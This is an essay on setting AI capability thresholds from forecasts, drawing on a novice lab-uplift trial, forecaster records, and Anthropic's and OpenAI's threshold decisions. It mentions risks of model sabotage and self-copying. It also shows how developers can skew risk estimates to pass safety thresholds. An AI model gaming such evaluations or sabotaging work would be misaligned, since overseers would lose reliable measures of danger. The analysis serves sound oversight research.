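Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. This gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but it is also weak evidence that AI did not help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

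The AI group did make more progress along the way. A larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

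The trial cannot rule out that the models of mid-2025 had already passed the strictest threshold derived from the risk curve. For a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the curve put the threshold at 10% of AI-assisted novices succeeding, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. The trial does suggest that the models were still well below the 29% threshold for a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points.

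### What the forecasters expected

The 77 people in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted the result before they knew it. Hong and colleagues made their own assumptions when deciding how many participants to recruit.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 27% | 12% |
| Virologists (median) | 40% | 30% |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 40% | 19% |
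| Result | 5% | 7% |

The panel's overall median forecast for the internet group, 12%, was not clearly wrong, since sampling error alone gives that group's success rate a range of about 3% to 14%. The forecast for the AI group was much too high, and even the superforecasters' 16% was above the confidence interval. So the forecasters were mostly wrong about how much AI would help. The people who designed the trial, and had run pilot tests, also overestimated this.

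Superforecasters came closest to the trial's result, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts for the AI group with everyone else's and got a p-value of 0.065, just short of the usual standard for significance. For superforecasters against the two expert groups, it was 0.24. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents at random, the same order appeared in more than three quarters of the samples. This is decent evidence about which group forecast better, but only for a single trial.

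The ranking also depends on which quantity is scored. Virologists expected far too many beginners to succeed, but their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2, and the whole panel's a factor of 2.25. Virologists may therefore have been the best judges of how much AI would help, despite being the worst at judging how hard the work is for a beginner. However, a ratio of two medians is a crude measure of what a typical virologist thought.

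Learning the result had a limited effect on forecasts of harm. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten of them superforecasters, started with a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel, and ended at 0.10%. Better judges of uplift may see less danger. It may also be that people who expect little from AI in general gave low answers to both questions and happened to be right about the one that has resolved.

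### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

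Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, show a similar gap. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28%, about half of the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored on their own. AI has made a large difference on other tasks that need only a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

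But the models' errors also contributed to the result, which matters more for future forecasts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The models often gave wrong advice on a part of the DNA task that required no manual skill, and many participants who seemed to have failed at the lab work had started from a wrong plan. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

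If so, the panel may have been wrong mainly about the date. After seeing the result, its members cut their forecasts and expected the success rate with AI to stay low even in 2030. They would have been right to do so if the obstacle was hands-on skill, which will still be an obstacle in 2030, but they may have overcorrected if it was bad advice. Only repeating the study with newer models can settle this, because advice that looks better on paper may still not get a beginner through the practical steps.

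### Progress that came early

Forecasters made the opposite error about what AI models would be able to do by themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey, most participants thought no model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, it found that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants expected. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

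These two errors involve some of the same technology. The AI group in the Active Site trial had access to o3, which had reached expert-team level at least five years earlier than forecast. A few months later, o3 and the other models in the trial gave beginners no detectable advantage at the full task. Anyone who had corrected their forecasts after the test by assuming that everything would happen sooner than expected would have done even worse on the trial.

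The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022, provides a slightly longer record. Participants forecast AI performance on three academic tests by mid-2025 and the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3% and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. The institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was.

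Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters in the tournament, but did worse on the laboratory trial. Both results would make sense if superforecasters simply tend to expect less change from AI, which helps their accuracy when the change is small and hurts it when the change is large. If so, neither result is good evidence of which group can tell in advance whether a change will be small or large, and someone placing a threshold needs forecasters who can.

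A better record may come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the survey that asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress. It has regularly surveyed AI experts and superforecasters since 2025, and the institute plans to use the answers to identify who forecasts AI best. But many of the questions concern 2030 or later, so the results so far mostly show what experts expect rather than how accurate their forecasts are.

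### A consistency test

AI's early success on the virology test allows an indirect check of a forecast of harm. In the institute's survey, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team in early 2026. AI had already done so. Once people know that C is true, their P(H) should equal their P(H | C). So if the experts' views have not changed since the survey, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%.

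Parry and colleagues asked their own panel about 2028 after o3 had reached that level. The median answer was 0.3%, a fifth of the conditional forecast and the same as the earlier experts' unconditional forecast. At least three quarters of the later panel answered 1% or less.

This suggests that people overreact to hypothetical capabilities. People asked to suppose that AI outperforms the best virologists may picture a very different world. When AI did outperform them, the world looked much the same, and few people seem to have raised their estimates. The 2025 experts had also expected this capability after 2030, so they may have imagined that a model with it by early 2026 would be extraordinary in other ways too.

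The later panel also changed its estimates less in response to a real result than to a hypothetical change of similar size. Its members had expected 27% of AI-assisted novices to succeed. When they learned that only 5% had, their median risk forecast fell by only a third. When they considered hypothetical trials, raising the success rate from 5% to 25% more than doubled the median. However, they had also seen one another's forecasts before answering again, and the hypothetical trials used newer models.

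The main comparison is also inconclusive. The surveys had different participants, and superforecasters and virologists made up more than half of the later panel. Some members of that panel may not have known about the test result. The later survey also defined the outcome more broadly, counting outbreaks that either killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. This should have made its forecasts higher, which makes the gap more puzzling. To test consistency properly, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question before and after a model met the condition.

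The most important difference may be safeguards. The Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025. The later panel may have given a low forecast partly because it expected companies to keep these precautions in place.

Whether a threshold should move depends on which explanation is right. If the 2025 experts overreacted, the capability is less dangerous than they said and the total risk in 2028 is about 0.3%. AI can then hardly be adding more than 0.3 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.5 points would put the threshold above this level of performance. If safeguards explain the gap, both forecasts could be right. A model this capable would still add 1.2 points without safeguards and would be well past the threshold, so the low forecast would not justify removing the safeguards.

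### The case that these probabilities are too unreliable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject forecasts of AI existential risk altogether. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways.

Forecasters can estimate some risks from similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. They can estimate other risks from theory. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. No comparable theory relates AI progress to extinction, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, while the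 superforecaster at the 25th percentile put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, a common reason to trust a forecaster, is no help with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives an answer below 1%. G therefore overstates every risk smaller than that, some of them enormously. These risks make up a small part of the record, and each barely worsens G's score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G would each need to make about 100 million forecasts to give F a 95% chance of coming out ahead on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

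These figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck affects each separately. If both answered the same questions, they would differ only on the rare events. On the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough with the logarithmic score, including about 1,000 on events with a true probability below 1%. That many questions is still far more than anyone can ask of a virologist, but an AI forecasting system like the ones Abaluck proposes could answer them in an afternoon. The harder problem is Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that skill may not carry over from one subject to another. A system that was well calibrated on a thousand rare events in business and politics might still be wrong about bioterrorism.

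They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it penalises a forecaster without limit for giving 0% to something that happens. Someone who thinks a risk lies between one in a million and 1% has good reason to answer near the top of that range, since the score rewards reporting the average of the probabilities they find plausible, and high values pull that average up. This effect of the score is not a bias when setting a threshold, because a tolerance that limits the probability of harm should be compared with that average.

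Their deeper objection is about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of a model must give a reason to the people who would have used it, and a panel's estimate of 3% is not a reason unless someone can explain the estimate.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can describe anyone's uncertainty about anything, including unique events. They had anticipated this objection. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, but say that these particular probabilities are badly supported.

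Aryeh Englander raises an objection that is harder to answer in the comments on the AI Snake Oil essay. Englander accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but points out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk is itself a forecast about AI and extinction. They offer a partial defence in the essay, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for bans, but it is less persuasive when a company wants to release a product that might help someone kill other people, who also have a claim to be left alone.

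Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only weakly to capability thresholds. They are writing about extinction, and they say forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. Biological attacks have at least a few precedents, and cyberattacks have many. Researchers can also break the path to harm into steps and test some of them, as the Active Site trial did for laboratory skill. But the objection about legitimacy applies fully to a regulator that imposes a threshold on every company, especially if forecasters disagree as widely as Parry and colleagues' respondents did at first.

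Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because these resolve often enough to show who forecasts well. So far, milestone forecasts have been among the least accurate. Experts forecasting results on the virology test and superforecasters forecasting results on the Mathematical Olympiad were badly wrong. But we can check that they were wrong and by how much, which we can't do for the 1.5% forecast.

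### Which errors move a threshold

An error in forecasting AI progress changes when a model reaches a threshold, but does not by itself change where the threshold belongs. If an added risk of half a point corresponds to 29% of novices succeeding, it does so whether a model reaches that level in 2027 or 2035. The harm from the error is lost preparation time. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when it needs them to work reliably. Recent filters for biological and chemical questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that had trusted the forecasts of 2030 or later would have had no safeguards ready in April 2025.

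Errors about progress can still affect a threshold indirectly, through what experts infer from a capability's early arrival when they answer conditional questions.

Whether an error about uplift moves a threshold depends on the unit in which the threshold is stated. Suppose a company has a tolerance of 0.1 points, which corresponds to 10% of novices succeeding, but states its threshold as a score on a virology test because tests are cheap. It has to forecast how much a model with a given score will help novices. Parry and colleagues' panel expected 27% of novices to succeed with models that included o3, so a company relying on that forecast would have set its threshold below o3's score. The trial's best estimate was 5%. If that estimate is right, the company would have restricted models that did not yet provide the help it was worried about.

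If the company states the threshold as a success rate in a trial, a measurement replaces the forecast. But the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between, so companies would still need to forecast uplift between trials. The measurement could also be too low. Righetti notes that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, but a determined attacker can take the time to learn and wait for the tools.

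An error in estimating how much harm a given amount of uplift would cause moves the threshold, whatever unit is used, and no trial can correct it. Jackson and colleagues list validating risk models among the field's open problems. A twofold error was enough to greatly shift the thresholds derived from the risk curve, and the two medians compared in the consistency test differed by a factor of five.

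Cyber risk is one area where forecasts of harm can be checked against a substantial record. In Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, the median forecasts of yearly damage were at least ten times the past average, even assuming the AI capability in question didn't exist. The future may be worse than the past, but if respondents inflated all their answers by a similar factor, they also exaggerated the harm that AI would add, and a threshold based on those forecasts would be far too strict.

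## The incentive to choose convenient numbers

The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. But a company that asks for a forecast often stands to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer. By the time it needs a threshold, it may have spent months building a model, and it knows roughly how capable that model is. It can work out which thresholds would be convenient, then look for a forecast that produces one of them.

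Fixing the tolerance in advance solves only part of this problem. Koessler and colleagues concede that it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate.

### Seven choices

Turning a forecast into a threshold takes at least seven choices, and each has a respectable option that lets more capable models through. A company can therefore get a low estimate without inventing anything.

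| Choice | Option that raises the threshold | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | More superforecasters, fewer virologists | Superforecasters came closest to the result of the Active Site trial |
| Harm | Only attacks for which the model was necessary | Attackers could have got other help elsewhere |
| Time horizon | The first 12 months after release | Later years are harder to forecast |
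| Baseline | The models already on sale | Withholding one more model prevents little harm |
| Safeguards | The company's planned filters work | The company does intend to use them |
| Averaging rule | The median answer | One careless answer cannot dominate it |
| Tolerance | A limit from a permissive industry | Society already accepts that much risk |

Suppose each of the seven choices has two options, and the more convenient one gives half the added risk of the other (or, for the tolerance, allows twice as much). The most convenient combination is then 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, times as lenient as the least convenient. This excludes the choice between asking for percentages and asking for odds, which can matter even more.

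The baseline can be stretched further than the table shows. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a company may include in the baseline the models it expects its rivals to release. If it may, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### An eightfold cut in three steps

The risk curve from Parry and colleagues' survey shows that a company would need only a few of these choices. On that curve, a company that has promised to accept at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk should set its threshold at the point where 10% of AI-assisted novices succeed in the laboratory.

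Suppose it then builds a model that would get 30% of novices through. On the curve, this model adds 0.52 points of risk, more than five times the tolerance. The company makes three choices:

1. It counts only attacks for which its model was necessary. The panel thinks half the attackers could have managed with a rival's model.
2. It counts only harm in the first year after release. Half of the remaining attackers would need longer.
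3. It assumes that its planned filters work, and the panel expects them to stop half of those who are left.

| Choices made | Added risk at 25% success (points) | Added risk at 50% success (points) | Threshold | Added risk from the company's model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1.00 | 10% | 0.52 |
| First | 0.20 | 0.50 | 15% | 0.26 |
| First and second | 0.10 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.13 |
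| All three | 0.05 | 0.125 | about 42% | 0.065 |

The model is now well below the threshold, and the company still publishes a tolerance of 0.1 points. But on the original curve, a 42% threshold corresponds to a tolerance of 0.8 points, so the company has in effect raised its tolerance eightfold without announcing it.

A reviewer would probably accept each choice on its own but could more easily challenge how they combine, because multiplying the three halves assumes that they don't overlap. The attackers whom the filters turn away may also be the ones who could have used a rival's model, and the first choice has already removed them from the count. If the overlap were complete, the third choice would remove nobody else and the threshold would stay at 25%, below the company's model.

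### Koessler and colleagues' remedies

Koessler and colleagues also warn that because risk estimates are uncertain and subjective, companies can produce the results they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". They think the temptation is clearest when one estimate decides whether a model goes on sale. When forecasts for several levels of capability help to set a threshold, they affect that decision less directly, but companies can still see the connection.

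The temptation should also depend on timing. A company that sets a threshold years before any model comes near it doesn't yet know which threshold would be convenient. But early forecasts are also the least informed, as the virology test showed, so the company has good reasons to revise them later, when it does know.

One proposed remedy is for regulators to check companies' estimates. Another is to require more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. A third is to divide the path to harm among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one would estimate how much AI helps with the idea, and others would cover acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one stage cannot tell what answer would bring the total below the tolerance.

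The third remedy is clever, but the company still defines the stages and multiplies the answers. It also does little about a bias that every assessor shares. If all five assessors underestimate by a fifth, the product falls to about a third of its proper value (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33). Outside assessors help only if the company can't choose people whose views it already knows, which is an argument for independent elicitation and audit.

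### Two official estimates

Government agencies have faced similar incentives, and two American cases show how far apart official risk estimates can be.

The first example is the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its 1986 report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

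*Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 0.025%. A loss by then was therefore almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the lower one. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's reliability to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. The estimate did not prove that anyone had been dishonest, even though it was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 and the managers had an obvious interest in it.

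The second case is the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, a laboratory for studying dangerous animal diseases. The Department of Homeland Security's first assessment, in 2010, implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years. Congress made construction money depend on a revised assessment. The 2012 revision put the chance at about 0.11%, more than 600 times lower.

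The department had improved the design, so some of the fall may have been real. But the National Research Council, which reviewed both assessments, found that the new figure relied on overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error. It also criticised how the department had handled dependencies between events, the same weakness as in the three halvings above. Someone reading only the headline figure would not have noticed these choices in the details of the risk model.

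### The cut-offs for Claude Opus 4

The choices available to AI companies show only that they have the opportunity to pick convenient numbers. Evidence of abuse would be something like a company withholding an expert panel's inconvenient forecast, or raising its thresholds whenever a model came close to them. There is little public evidence of either, partly because companies have published so few forecasts.

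Even a numerical cut-off can be hard to check, as Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows. The company had tested how much its models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and it set cut-offs for how much help would be too much. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reported that they could not tell where these cut-offs came from. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how help in the trial translated into help in the real world, and that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model", which it did not publish.

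One cut-off also seems to make little sense. The threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the score of people using only the internet, who scored 25%, which puts it at 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have reached it. Ho and Berg suggest that the scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic did not say. Keeping the marking scheme secret may have kept useful information from attackers, but it is hard to see how the range of scores could have helped them.

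This may be the closest a developer has come to basing a cut-off on a forecast, and outsiders could not repeat any part of the calculation. But it is poor evidence of abuse, because Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway. It did so because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. Ho and Berg found the decision largely justified, despite their low opinion of the tests.

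Ho and Berg were more worried that companies might report too little or not test hard enough. They compared eight developers in June 2025 and found that Anthropic had described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI had described four for o3 and o4-mini. The biological section of OpenAI's report was also much shorter than those for some of its earlier models. They found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run such tests. If a company doesn't run a test, it won't find that its model has crossed a threshold, however carefully the threshold was derived.

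### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Outsiders know much more about Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because METR has seen some of the private data. Anthropic counts a doubling when its models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace, and it must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would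 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version still "overall understates" the acceleration. People who read the news in August had little way of knowing how close the judgement was. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported only that the company did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast.

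The public statement was accurate, since the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of two, and Anthropic's private doubts mostly supported the same conclusion. The statement did not mention that the estimate was almost at the threshold. The omission was convenient, but nothing published suggests that anyone changed the estimate itself.

There was certainly room to change it. METR's later assessment, which covered the period up to October, put the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Progress had also been relatively slow before late 2025, so a company could make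 the acceleration look smaller by choosing a faster period as its baseline.

Another choice is whether to count only the part of the increase attributed to AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. Counting only that share would reduce a factor of 1.9 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Anthropic's wording doesn't require this subtraction, but a small change to the wording would.

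The choice of evidence matters even more. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence about the company's progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered the February report, had already criticized staff surveys because calibrated answers are hard to get. It also said the February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

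### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic then declared the threshold met by expectation, the opposite of what the objection predicts. It did so in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of that paperwork. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold.

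A company intent on staying below its threshold could have waited for more data. However, investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of a securities filing, which gives it an incentive to disclose. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that research was speeding up. Crossing this threshold also burdens the company relatively little. The plans Zinner describes include recording critical development work, security research and systematic checks of how well aligned the models are, all of which are far less demanding than a pause.

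Outsiders cannot judge whether the expectation was reasonable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic based its decision on this kind of evidence. METR conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

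Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because helping rivals accelerate would increase the risk that the threshold is meant to control. But with the redactions in place, readers couldn't tell whether a forecast was candid or merely convenient. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to demand the full report.

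METR's review is better than no outside check. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, interviewed about 15 staff members, and could say where a redaction affected its findings. It accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it access to their models. But Anthropic decided which data requests to refuse, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

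### Thresholds that moved

Companies have also changed thresholds, or announced changes, as their models approached them. Anthropic reduced its 2023 threshold for self-copying models to a checkpoint, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its newest models outgrow it. Both companies may simply have learned more about the risks. But neither had published a forecast for its original threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which belief changed or whether the new evidence justified the change.

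OpenAI's decision to pause parts of Astra's development is evidence against the most cynical view. The company announced the pause on 7 August 2026 (X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026), more than three weeks before it said Astra had met the Critical threshold. It accepted a delay when it could have disputed the test results. The rewritten framework will be a further test of that view, particularly if it sets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity above Astra's level.

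### Bias in the other direction

The researchers who write the forecasting questions also have an interest in the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worried people are more likely to become forecasters of AI risk, and the same suspicion applies to these researchers. Much of this research depends on donors who regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. A finding that AI adds almost nothing to the risk of an epidemic would make the next study harder to fund. Some companies may also gain from high estimates. A developer with strong safeguards could welcome a strict common threshold that its rivals can't afford to meet.

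The three choices in the worked example can be reversed just as easily. If a panel's organisers make three defensible choices that each double the added risk, the threshold for a tolerance of 0.1 points falls from 10% to about 6%, barely above the 5% of novices who succeed without AI help. People with opposite motives could therefore use the same survey to place the threshold anywhere between 6% and 42%.

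This incentive doesn't mean that companies should avoid numbers, because thresholds without numbers are harder to challenge. A company that wants to release a model can decide that the model's help is not "significant" or "meaningful" without making any of the seven choices explicitly, and a critic can only reply that the help seems significant. METR could object to Anthropic's public summary because the threshold was a doubling and the private figures came to 1.97. Ho and Berg could notice that five times 25% is more than 100%. In the worked example, a company that had published its curve, tolerance and assumptions could not move its threshold from 10% to 42% without visibly changing at least one of them. If it had published only the 42%, others could not tell that it had made three convenient choices.

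## Placing thresholds without numerical forecasts

Because forecasts are easy to skew, a company might prefer to base its thresholds on something else. It could set a threshold at the capability level that opens a credible route to large-scale harm, or start safeguards once its tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. It could also set the threshold some distance below the level it thinks is dangerous, or accept a ban on certain capabilities. All of these options still require some judgement of how likely harm is, even though the company doesn't have to publish a probability.

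### Plausible routes to harm

A plausibility test, such as OpenAI's requirement of a traceable causal pathway, doesn't require estimates of the quantities forecasters know least about, such as how many people would try to make a virus. To show that a pathway is plausible, biologists only have to check that someone with the model could complete every step.

A plausibility test covers too much, because chemistry textbooks and search engines also lie on plausible routes to an attack. Nobody proposes restricting them, presumably because they help too little or because so few of their users want to attack anyone, and both reasons are judgements about likelihood. The test also can't distinguish between degrees of help. In the laboratory trial, a few novices succeeded with only the internet, so the route was already plausible without AI, and the test would give the same result if half the novices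 succeeded with AI.

The test works better when a capability lets people take a step that hardly anyone could take otherwise. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons is an example, because the company thinks only a few hundred people have the necessary expertise.

### What tests can no longer rule out

Anthropic applied its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. Its report on the decision, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, cites the fact that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. The report adds that Anthropic may remove or adjust the protections if it later concludes that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

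This approach relies on low test scores, which are more informative than high ones. Ho and Berg point out that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a high score is ambiguous because the tests omit so much of the practical work. The approach also gives a developer a reason to test thoroughly, because the safeguards stay on if the test is weak.

But this doesn't determine where the threshold belongs, because Anthropic could only fail to rule out a capability that it had already described. Ruling out a capability also involves two numbers, a level of capability and a degree of confidence. Suppose a company gives its model to 29 novices and none of them completes the laboratory work. The company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%. To exclude a rate of 1% with the same confidence, it would need 299 novices, all of whom failed. The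 Active Site trial excluded a success rate of 29% but not one of 10%. Someone has to judge how much harm each success rate would cause before deciding which ones a developer must exclude.

A company can also struggle to apply the rule as its models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible hedge, but growing doubt led Anthropic to report more rather than to declare that the model had crossed the threshold.

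How much doubt should trigger a response depends on how burdensome the response is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which reviews the company's first two and a half years of using thresholds, reports that the ASL-3 protections proved feasible and that the policy led the company to build better filters. A false alarm was therefore tolerable. Stopping development over every capability that nobody could rule out would be far more burdensome.

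### Safety margins

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They expect estimates of rare or novel catastrophes to produce a very broad range rather than a clear line.

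A company can set part of its safety margin without forecasting harm. Suppose it believes that danger begins when 29% of AI-assisted novices succeed, and it tests each model on 77 novices. A model with a true rate of 29% will often score lower by chance. To have a 95% chance of catching such a model, the company must act once 16 novices succeed, which is about 21%. If it tests every six months and expects the success rate to rise by five percentage points between tests, it should act when about 16% succeed.

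The rest of the margin must cover uncertainty about where the danger begins. Nobody can test for that point with epidemics the way engineers can load a beam until it breaks. The 29% in this example came from the risk curve and a tolerance of half a point, and it would fall to 18% if the true risk were twice the forecast. Without a forecast, a company has to guess both the dangerous level and the size of the margin, so two companies could each claim a generous margin and still place their thresholds far apart.

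### Outright bans

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of banning capabilities to arms control and the laws of war. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines are based on the idea that some risks are intolerable however well they are managed. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign wants similarly clear and verifiable limits for AI. Jackson and colleagues also describe a proposal for a mixed system, with guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probability estimates for everything else.

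Bans depend least on forecasts when the banned thing has little legitimate use. A government can renounce landmines without estimating how many people they would injure. But an AI model's skill in virology that would help an attacker also helps vaccine developers, so anyone considering a ban on that skill has to weigh the loss to vaccine development against the harm prevented.

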